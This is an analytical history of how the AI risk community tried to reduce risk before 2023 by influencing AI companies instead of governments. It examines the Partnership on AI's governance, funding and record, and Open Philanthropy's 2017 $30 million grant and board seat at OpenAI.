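# Influencing AI companies rather than governments: a strategy for reducing AI risk before 2023 and how it turned out

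## Why AI companies looked easier to influence than governments

The AI risk community is a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who, from the 2000s on, treated advanced artificial intelligence as a possible cause of global catastrophe. Before 2023, many of its members tried to reduce that risk by changing the few companies building the technology rather than by persuading governments to regulate them. They funded one company and took a seat on its board, relied on published promises to cooperate, joined industry bodies, and went to work inside the companies. The reasoning took shape mostly between 2014 and 2018, in a few documents by people who read and advised one another. It combined arguments for focusing on the companies with worries about what governments would do if they paid attention too soon.

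### The community, its money and its terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the earliest organisations in the network, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that it first aimed to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), then turned in 2005 to the danger that such a system might harm or even wipe out humanity. AGI has many definitions, and this report uses the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to many more readers. Most people in the network came from two overlapping movements: the "rationalists", who gathered around Yudkowsky's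 writings on the blog LessWrong, and effective altruists, who tried to calculate where money and careers would do the most good.

Money for work on AI risk came from a handful of rich individuals and one large grantmaker. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to MIRI and, according to Open Philanthropy, later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first research grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) co-funded those grants in 2015 and made AI risk a priority in 2016. The field was small, and some of the same people worked with several of its organizations. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's officer in charge of AI risk, had worked at both FHI and the Future of Life Institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of Open Philanthropy's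 scientific advisers in 2013. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the political scientist said his Oxford group on AI governance had "almost a dozen" people. GovAI (2018), the group's annual report, listed Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its funders.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wrote about "transformative AI" rather than AGI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within twenty years.

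The risks from advanced AI fell into two parts, which Bostrom called the control problem and the political problem. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people whom such systems empower to use them for the common good. Technical work on the control problem is now called alignment research. Dewey made nearly the same distinction in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, separating misalignment risks from strategic risks, which concern how influential actors respond to advanced AI. The division matters for the choice between companies and governments because alignment looks like a job for engineers, while the political problem, on its face, looks like a job for states.

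### The case for the companies

The argument started from the small number of companies trying to build advanced AI. DeepMind, which began in 2010, was by Campos and Schiff's account the first company whose stated mission was to develop AGI. OpenAI followed at the end of 2015, as a non-profit. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) listed Google (by then DeepMind's owner), Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as leading developers, and mentioned OpenAI as a newcomer. These were the predecessors of what people now call frontier developers, or labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. With so few companies, there were few people to persuade. The companies were also more likely to be able to restrain one another, since, as Bostrom pointed out, a race to the bottom on safety is harder to avoid when there are more competitors.

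Labs might also be the first to know when powerful AI was close. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) asked readers to imagine that within a year a leading lab comes to believe that one big push, lasting 6 to 24 months, would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. People its leaders already trusted could then advise them while it still mattered, whereas people who had spent the previous years building relationships in government might hear about it late.

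This step had a weakness that was visible even then. The list of companies was short when nobody was making money from AGI, and the argument included no reason to expect it to stay short once somebody did.

The people running the companies also already took the risk seriously, or at least talked about it. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Bostrom thanked Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman for comments on his 2016 paper. Musk said he helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that one person or a small group would monopolise AI. Risk researchers could talk to such people without first having to convince them that the subject was not science fiction.

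Karnofsky tested how far this sympathy went. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he reported that Open Philanthropy had asked 35 researchers for confidential conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and got 25. About three-quarters of those were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. There were fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Apart from the strong sceptics, most were broadly supportive and had not thought about the matter much. This is encouraging evidence that researchers were willing to talk, but rather weak evidence that they were convinced, because agreeing with a polite funder in private committed them to nothing. Karnofsky also wrote that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive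 to engage with these risks.

Safety work also seemed to need access to systems that only the companies had. Bostrom reasoned that when a company keeps its systems secret, outside experts cannot help make them safer or more powerful, but he thought safety would probably gain more from their help. A developer gets frequent, objective feedback on whether a system works and much less on whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety, and outsiders can help correct this. Outsiders may also care more about safety as a public good. He therefore recommended that developers find ways to let external researchers in without disclosing too much.

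Another reason to be inside the companies was that some necessary part of the control mechanism might be impossible to invent or install until the rest of the system was nearly complete. Bostrom gave the example of a control method that takes six more months to design and test after the AI is otherwise fully functional. If alignment is like that, the people who matter most are those inside the leading company at the time, and work done years earlier at a university may not fit the system that gets built. Karnofsky was more optimistic about early technical work. He listed problems that researchers could study right away, such as how to stop a system that learns from a reward signal from tampering with that signal, and his plans for 2016 leaned towards academic centres, fellowships and workshops. Others in the community concluded that, because safety researchers need access, they should take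 jobs at the labs.

Bostrom's argument for outsiders rests on their independence, and an outsider who accepts a salary and shares in the company loses some of that independence. He remarked that an exceptionally altruistic group might do better to keep outsiders away, but added in a footnote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic, whether they are or not.

The last step in the argument was that it helped to act early. Dafoe wanted to build the principles and mechanisms that the world would later need into present arrangements, "when the stakes are relatively low". People agree more readily to share a prize when nobody knows who will win it, and he suggested that this might already make it possible to secure collective commitments to redistribute wealth from AI. Bostrom thought that early habits could last, either because they became norms among researchers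 or because a developer made a commitment that it could not easily back out of. His list of measures to make competition less intense included joint research ventures, cross-holdings of shares, and formal or informal pledges of collaboration. Developers who expected to gain even from a rival's success would have less reason to put speed before safety.

But Bostrom also saw that a developer able to reverse a policy whenever it likes has not credibly committed to it. He was writing about openness, but the same is true of any promise a company makes to itself.

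### The case for keeping away from governments

Four worries about governments recur in the community's discussions, and the documents of the time do not support them equally well.

The weakest reason for favoring companies was the worry that officials were not interested in AI. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), one participant recalled that for fifteen years the economy and health care had been orders of magnitude more salient to the average person than AGI. That comment describes public opinion, not officials' views, and was written after ChatGPT had changed public opinion. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that leaders of both governments and firms were asking for policy guidance, and that scholars had almost none to offer. Karnofsky found government funders who were interested in the area but seemed to work under heavy constraints.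 Most likely, officials did care about AI where it affected jobs, drones and industrial strategy, but had little interest in the possibility that machines might escape human control.

Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive" because it would slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He considered premature intervention by government agencies already a real risk, because the press had exaggerated the danger. He also worried that his own grantees would prompt regulation, since people whom a foundation pays to think about the misuse of AI have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

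Lobbying governments also risked undermining the company strategy. Many AI researchers opposed regulation, and Karnofsky expected that some of them would turn hostile to any talk of risk if they came to associate it with calls for new laws. The company strategy depended on their goodwill, so lobbying could damage it even if no new laws passed.

None of the three writers said explicitly that bad rules would be hard to repeal, but it follows from what they did say. If good arrangements last because someone made them early, bad ones presumably last for the same reason. Dafoe gave bans on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and nuclear energy as examples of public opinion driving technology policy, and asked what kinds of public reaction might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation" of AI. Bostrom wrote that technocrats look at the European debate over GMOs and conclude that a useful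 technology would have met fewer obstacles if scientific and political elites had dominated the conversation. Believers in direct democracy, he wrote, reply that AI is too important to leave to programmers, technology executives or government insiders. In practice, people who tried to influence companies rather than governments were taking the technocratic approach, whatever they thought about democracy.

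The most serious worry was a military race. Race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work because a slower rival loses, were bad enough between companies, but Dafoe feared they could be far worse between states. He thought that the mere belief among governments and publics that AI had great military potential could be enough to start a race, with states taking over the lead from firms, pouring in money and treating AI research as a matter of national security. His precedent was Sputnik. The Eisenhower administration knew about Soviet progress, did not want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was not a significant development, but American technology policy changed course within months. He also asked what the AI equivalent might be of the "Einstein-Szilard letter", the scientists' warning to President Roosevelt in 1939 that came before the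 American atomic bomb project. The comparison was uncomfortable for people working to warn the world that AI could be extraordinarily powerful, because their warnings might help start a race.

Bostrom added that if developers are open about what their systems can do, a government can more easily see when and where to nationalise their work. He did not assume this would be a disaster, since that depends on who would otherwise control advanced AI.

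In these documents, Dafoe comes nearest to predicting that the subject would become partisan. He asked, as a research question, whether regulating AI or taxing AI companies could become a target of political campaigns, as already seemed to be happening in Europe. He cited studies that linked exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties in Europe and for Donald Trump in 2016, but he did not firmly predict that AI safety would become one party's issue.

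These authors were concerned with the order and timing of government action and did not oppose it. Most of Dafoe's agenda is about states, and he called an international agency that sets safety standards "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". Karnofsky was willing to fund independent analysis of whether and when to regulate, even if for the foreseeable future the analysts only made the case against it. In the meantime, individuals largely decided for themselves what to do. One participant in the 2023 discussion had expected the subject to go mainstream and the quality of debate to fall when it did. This participant had decided to concentrate on advising people who make important decisions, and gave this as a major reason for joining an industry lab. Another remembered that the community's thinkers had little faith in the wider public conversation and had sometimes actively discouraged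 people from trying to reach it.

### What had to be true

Gaining a friendly hearing, making a grant (as Open Philanthropy did to OpenAI in 2017) or taking a job on a safety team could reduce risk only if the company then acted differently from how it would have acted anyway. Karnofsky raised the possibility that this difference, the counterfactual impact, would be close to zero, because well-funded labs had already shown interest in reducing the risks and might do all the relevant work without his help. It could also be negative, if the community's money, talent or reputation helped a company build dangerous systems sooner.

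The influence then had to survive commercial pressure. Most of what the companies offered was voluntary commitments, public safety promises that no law requires a company to keep, and these would be tested when keeping them hurt the company commercially. In 2016, Bostrom described how a developer in a close race may be unable to pause without losing its lead to a competitor, or to accept a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable. A promise a research lab makes when it has no product and no close rival is weak evidence of what it will do once it has both.

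Finally, influence over one company had to spread to other companies and into law. Persuading one developer is of limited use if another goes ahead without safeguards, and Bostrom expected that a large enough group of competitors would include at least one team willing to do so. Agreements between companies could help, but antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, for example by restricting output. Two labs that agree to slow down together may therefore be breaking the law unless the authorities grant a safe harbor, a rule stating in advance that conduct within set limits will not count as illegal. Governments could instead require all companies to follow the best one's practice, but advocates would then have to approach the officials they had put off approaching, and by that time the companies would have much more to lose from regulation and much more money to oppose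 it.

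## The Partnership on AI: a joint body founded by companies in 2016

From 2016, one organisation offered a way to reach several AI developers at once. On 28 September that year, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, a non-profit known as the Partnership on AI. Google's DeepMind helped to set it up. According to *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016), the founders wanted it to do research and recommend best practices on topics such as the fairness, transparency and reliability of AI systems. They also announced that it did not intend to lobby governments.

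Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who co-chaired the new body with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, presented it as a way of opening the companies up to one another and to outsiders. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote of "breaking down barriers between AI teams across leading companies". Parloff thought the founders were trying, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI while they competed to sell it. Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, more or less confirmed this when he said he hoped the Partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society". A company can have both motives, but one that mainly wants trust has reason to do only as much as trust requires, which may be much less than safety requires.

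The AI risk community welcomed the news. Conn (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute, called the Partnership "exciting" and noted that IBM's representative, Francesca Rossi, sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. The Partnership brought rival companies together, but as a forum for discussing best practices it was much weaker than the joint ventures and cross-holdings of shares that Bostrom had suggested.

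Apple joined in January 2017 as a founding member. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reprinted the Partnership's statement, which also named six independent directors with the same voting power as the six from the companies. They were Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and the economist Jason Furman. Because OpenAI was then a non-profit, one of the six seats meant to balance the companies went to a lab that was trying to build AGI.

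In May 2017 the Partnership on AI admitted 22 more organisations, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch, UNICEF, Intel and McKinsey. The partnership now brought together people who worried about human extinction and people who worried about privacy, jobs and police surveillance.

### Who pays, who votes and what members owe

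The founding companies paid for the Partnership's first years through multi-year grants, and every for-profit member makes a yearly contribution. Foundations supply the rest. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the main corporate funding is legally a charitable gift for general running costs, so it cannot give a company a say over a particular project.

The Partnership's budget was tiny for companies the size of its founders. According to tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, it took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million in 2017 and 2018 combined. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. In 2024 it took in $9.0 million and had a small surplus.

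The bylaws require as many non-profit as company directors, and Google and DeepMind share a seat that rotates each year. The board approves the overall research programme and admits new members, but has no say over the conclusions of individual projects. This protects findings once work is under way, but does less to keep company interests out of the choice of work. Partnership on AI's *How We Work* lists criteria for starting a line of work, including whether members are committed to it, for example with money, and whether they might adopt the recommendations. A topic on which the companies will not act does badly on both criteria. The filings list Horvitz, a Microsoft executive, as chair every year from 2017 to 2023, although for most of that time his vice chair was Sears, from the non-profit side.

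Working groups produced the early texts. According to Heer, a member of the fairness group, a members' meeting and follow-up surveys led to three initial groups, on safety-critical AI, on fair, transparent and accountable AI, and on AI, labour and the economy. Each wrote its own charter. A Partnership on AI agenda for the fairness group allotted members 45 minutes to discuss, amend and finalise a draft charter, after which the co-chairs were to present a project plan for members to work through in the same way. Later the Partnership relied more on steering committees, which are small groups of invited members and outside experts who advise its staff. It also runs pilots, in which an organisation tests a recommendation on its own systems and reports back.

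The only firm obligation on a company that joins the Partnership is a yearly payment. The Partnership's *Tenets* are eight principles that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Under one of them, members work to make AI "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and oppose AI that would violate human rights. The *Tenets* include no deadlines, inspections or penalties for breaking them. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a given product violates human rights, so two members can sign the same tenet and hold opposite views on what it forbids.

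### Safety work and who used it

The safety group first met on 24 May 2018, at Microsoft in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the EFF, and Ashish Kapoor, a researcher at Microsoft. The announcement, Partnership on AI's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018), mentioned both urgent short-term questions, such as how to make a system behave well in uncertain or hostile surroundings, and longer-term ones. The group's charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, begins with more basic questions about who defines what it means for a technology to be safe, how developers choose the constraints and values they build in, and how much influence users and regulators should have over that choice. Another question is whether good measurements of safety could push others to work on it.

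These are sensible questions, and some of them bear on alignment. But the Partnership on AI's summary of the group's remit emphasised "safety-critical environments", such as hospitals and roads, where a faulty system can hurt people. That is a rather different concern from machines escaping human control. In the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the answer on the biggest risks from AI covers safety and trustworthiness, fairness, transparency and effects on society, but does not mention catastrophe. An organisation with so many kinds of member was always likely to describe danger in terms they could all accept.

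Most of the record of what followed comes from *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline that the Partnership on AI published for its tenth anniversary. It is self-reported and celebratory, so it probably leaves out failures, but it should include the successes.

The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, collects reports of AI systems that failed so that developers can learn from one another's mistakes. It now holds more than 1,000 reports. The timeline calls it essential to researchers and developers but names no developer that changed a system because of it. The database may be the safety output that depends least on company goodwill, because outsiders can report a failure even if the company responsible objects.

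*Publication Norms for Responsible AI* followed in 2021. It addressed Bostrom's concern that openly published research can help people who want to misuse it or who are less careful. In 2022 Meta cited this guidance when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. The citation shows that Meta's researchers had read the guidance and thought it worth mentioning. It doesn't show whether the guidance changed how Meta released the model, since a company can also cite a norm to support a decision it had already made.

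In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. This was its closest work to the concerns of the AI risk community, but it came late. ChatGPT was already out, and the leading developers had set up their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which had no civil-society members. Governments were also preparing their first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the Partnership took its work. If a developer tested its models more carefully in 2024 than in 2022, several other explanations are likelier than the Partnership's guidance.

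The guidance had some influence after publication. In 2025 the organisation published a report on how model providers document the effects of their models in use, which the US standards agency NIST cited, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The Partnership also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission accepted as a way to meet the requirements of the AI Act. ABOUT ML, its earlier work on documenting machine-learning systems, appeared in the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights. The Partnership had promised not to lobby governments, but its most lasting effect may have come through them. Its promise left room for this, since Lyons, its first executive director, told Congress that the Partnership was "not a lobbying organization" but did intend to be a resource to policymakers.

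### Two members leave in 2020

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. Its resignation letter contains two complaints, one more serious than the other.

Access Now had joined in the hope of changing corporate behaviour, but reported that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also found that the role of civil society in the Partnership was shrinking. Access Now wanted red lines and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, but members disagreed so widely that the Partnership's outputs were of no use to it. In its letter, Access Now conceded that these outputs could never match its positions.

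The second complaint is about a normal result of working by consensus. VentureBeat pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition, while the ACLU and the EFF were campaigning to ban it. All four were members of the Partnership, which published an educational resource on the technology and took no position on its use. An organisation that wanted a ban should not have expected the Partnership to support one.

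The first complaint is harder to dismiss. Access Now had seen only one year of the Partnership's work and might have missed changes inside the companies. But the Partnership had offered civil society groups a way to change the companies in return for their time and the use of their names. Small non-profits have few staff, and Access Now said it was leaving to put its effort where it would count for more.

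Terah Lyons, the executive director, replied to VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their membership and that she expected more to come of this work over the following year. Pressed for examples, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also said that the work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the issue internally, but would not name the companies. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership decides case by case where a public position would do most good.

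This list was weak. Entering a contest is easy for a technology company and may help its products, and no one outside can check anonymous examples. There was also a pattern in how the Partnership applied its case-by-case rule. In the same year, it took a stand against PATTERN, a government algorithm that the US Bureau of Prisons used to help decide whom to release early during the pandemic, but it stayed neutral on the product that belonged to two of its founders.

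Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to police that June, during the largest protests in US history and while rights groups were winning bans in several cities. The Partnership had not asked for a pause. This is some evidence that such companies respond faster to public pressure and the threat of legislation than to ongoing discussions within a membership body.

The other member to leave was Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had joined in October 2018 as the Partnership's first Chinese member. *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Wired, 2020) reported its departure in June 2020, and neither side denied it. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, Lyons said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, and Baidu said it was discussing renewing its membership.

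The financial reason is hard to believe on its own. Wired estimated that each company paid in the low to mid six figures, based on the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million and its 23 for-profit members. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so even half a million dollars would have been about 0.003% of it. Politics probably mattered more than money, though nobody has shown this directly. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group consultancy, told Wired that the whole subject of China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. The member list in the Partnership's 2025 report includes neither Baidu nor any other Chinese developer. Baidu's departure was the more serious of the two losses for anyone who feared a race between states, because the Partnership had briefly been one of the few bodies with both American and Chinese AI companies as members.

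### Did membership change what companies did?

The best evidence that it did concerns the people who label and clean the data used to train AI models. In 2021 the Partnership published recommendations on how companies should source this work responsibly, and DeepMind adopted them in 2022, though Lyons had hoped to see results sooner. The Partnership's framework on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video generated by AI, is another reasonable case. It began in 2023 with ten supporters, and by 2024 sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, had published accounts of how they applied it. These accounts are self-reported, but critics can check them more easily than they can check whether a company follows a tenet.

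Both cases concern matters on which a company can behave better with little sacrifice, without giving up a product or losing time to a rival. The timeline records no case in which a member delayed, withheld or restricted a model because of the Partnership, though one would expect an anniversary timeline to include any such case. This may have happened in private. Lyons's refusal to name companies shows how a body that depends on trust may have to keep its successes to itself, but then its defenders cannot use them as evidence.

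There are good arguments for bodies of this kind. Companies know things about their systems that regulators don't, and they are more likely to discuss them where no one can fine them. Outsiders hear the arguments and hold half the votes on the Partnership's board. Voluntary guidance can be ready years before a law, and officials can later borrow its definitions or procedures, as American and European officials did. Meetings can also lead to projects no one planned. According to the Partnership, conversations between its members in 2019 inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate effort to trace where images and video come from. In 2016 the realistic alternative was probably no joint body at all, because governments were not about to regulate general AI research.

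Critics can accept nearly all of this and still think the arrangement favours the companies. Companies gain credit for membership as soon as they join, whatever they do afterwards. Much of that credit comes from the non-profits, which can withdraw it only by resigning. A resignation does the companies little harm and leaves fewer critics inside the Partnership. Access Now, the EFF and Human Rights Watch are missing from the 2025 list. Access Now explained its reasons, and we cannot infer the other two's reasons from their absence alone, but the Partnership is worse off without all three. VentureBeat also found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders usually cannot tell who argued for weaker wording.

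Giving the Partnership the power to punish members might not have helped. Companies join by choice, supply about half of its money and can leave in any year, as Baidu did, so they would probably have stayed out of a body that could punish them. The main difficulty with industry-led bodies in general is that they can spread a practice members are already half willing to adopt, but have almost no influence over a member with a strong commercial reason to refuse. That commercial reason is strongest in the decisions the AI risk community cared about most, such as whether to hold back a powerful model while a competitor released one. Academics proposed closer forms of cooperation between developers in the same years, but the Partnership never became the place to carry them out.

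### The tenth year

The Partnership reached its tenth anniversary in September 2026 in good financial shape. In 2025, 53% of its revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy, and in May 2026 it announced a further $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund (Partnership on AI, 2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all still members. The members also include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic centre for alignment research. Anthropic is not a member, although Amodei, who now runs it, sat on the Partnership's first full board.

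The Partnership has shifted its attention as AI has changed, and in 2025 it published work on detecting failures in AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) while they are running. Its strategy for 2027 to 2031 is about trust in the companies and organisations that build and supply AI, with a particular focus on human connection, well-being and shared prosperity, and catastrophic risk is not central to its plans.

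The anniversary programme takes up the old complaint about accountability. The Partnership wrote that responsible AI requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept", and announced two projects to provide that evidence. One is a public hub where organisations can post what they are doing and what came of it, though companies will still choose what to post. The other is a yearly report on whether those actions have real results, guided by a working group that includes people from outside the membership.

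## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Six months after the Partnership on AI launched, Open Philanthropy tried a more direct approach with one developer. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including research that made its systems more capable.

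OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders, other AI labs, safety organisations and their own technical advisers. OpenAI was still a non-profit with no shares to sell, so a board seat was the obvious way for an outsider to get a formal say in its decisions.

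### The published reasoning

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Vicarious might have fitted too, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be sure. Google already owned DeepMind, so probably only OpenAI could offer an outsider a vote.

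Open Philanthropy expected labs like OpenAI to be essential to safety work. It thought that if industry overtook academia, these labs would largely determine whether researchers had a good place to study the risks of AI. The labs' interest would make the subject more respectable and create careers in it, and if transformative AI ever looked close, they would help shape policy discussions. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn about the field up close and get to know its leading researchers.

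Open Philanthropy wrote that its case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. If Karnofsky changed nothing as a board member, most of the reason for the grant would be gone. But Open Philanthropy added that it would expect general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership. It did not discuss the possibility that the money would do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, an objection that later critics made forcefully.

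The two organisations had once disagreed about strategy. OpenAI launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might increase them if, for example, institutions needed to keep a breakthrough secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to that concern, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with its own staff, and hoped that their different starting assumptions would make discussions more productive. The description was a judgement about character and intentions, and both sides had a reason to find that they agreed, since OpenAI hoped for money and Open Philanthropy hoped for a seat on OpenAI's board.

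Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for more alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for close analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also offered to connect OpenAI with groups working on AI risk, such as Bostrom's institute at Oxford. None of this required OpenAI to do anything. Karnofsky would have a vote and regular meetings, but beyond that his influence would depend on how persuasive he was.

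Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. It argued that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived sooner than expected, within twenty years or less. In that case OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it was better to be close to an organisation that would be central to AI development than to back one line of research. Open Philanthropy therefore thought the grant could be worth making even if it would probably achieve little, and wrote that it was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

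Open Philanthropy predicted OpenAI's importance correctly. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that OpenAI valued its non-profit's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky later described his job as finding ten things to do and having nine of them "fail embarrassingly" in the hope that one would be a big hit. But this reasoning works best when failure only wastes the grant money, as it does with a research grant. A grant to a company that is trying to build AGI can also make things worse, and the more important the company becomes, the more harm the grant could do.

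### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in two sentences and described no steps to limit their effect on its decision.

The ties matter because the decision relied heavily on advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI, which was asking for the money. Their advice on whether OpenAI was a leading lab was probably sound, and outsiders could check it against OpenAI's published research. It was much harder to check whether OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values, and people who live with a company's staff are not well placed to judge that.

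One defence of the arrangement is that very few people in 2017 understood both machine learning and the arguments about catastrophic risk, and most of them knew one another. A funder that avoided everyone with a connection would have had hardly anyone to consult. Open Philanthropy also saw the existing informal relationships as a reason to expect good communication. It disclosed the ties, so readers could discount its judgement as they saw fit.

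### How big $30 million was

The grant was large relative to what OpenAI actually received and spent, though small relative to the $1 billion in pledges its founders had announced. The figures below come from the tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Year | Spending | Contributions | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $13.8 million | $2.6 million |
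| 2017 | $28.7 million | $33.2 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $49.9 million | $2.2 million |

One yearly instalment of the grant equalled nearly 90% of OpenAI's total spending in 2016. If Open Philanthropy paid in equal parts on schedule, it covered about 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. Later years are not comparable because OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and, as WTOP News reported, the non-profit's expenses fell to $3.3 million that year. The non-profit received about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, far less than the $1 billion pledged. Open Philanthropy's grant would make up a little under a quarter of the amount received.

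OpenAI also had little cash in its early days. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, its 2016 application for tax-exempt status listed among its assets a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, one of its directors. Open Philanthropy was offering the same amount every year as a grant, which OpenAI would not have to repay.

The grant was also very large by the standards of the AI risk community. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, this renewed a $500,000 grant from 2016 and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research and remained sceptical overall, but it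 increased the amount after an outstanding machine-learning researcher gave a very positive review of one of MIRI's results. Further grants in 2019 and 2020 brought MIRI's general support to about $14.6 million, still less than half of OpenAI's $30 million.

Whether the difference in funding was fair depends on what each grant was for. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for research whose value it doubted, but it funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence, so comparing the two organisations' safety research would have been an odd way to set the size of the OpenAI grant.

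### The charge of mutual endorsement

A month after the announcement, Benjamin Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) disputed the view that the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a project concerned with safety. He called this "mutual validation".

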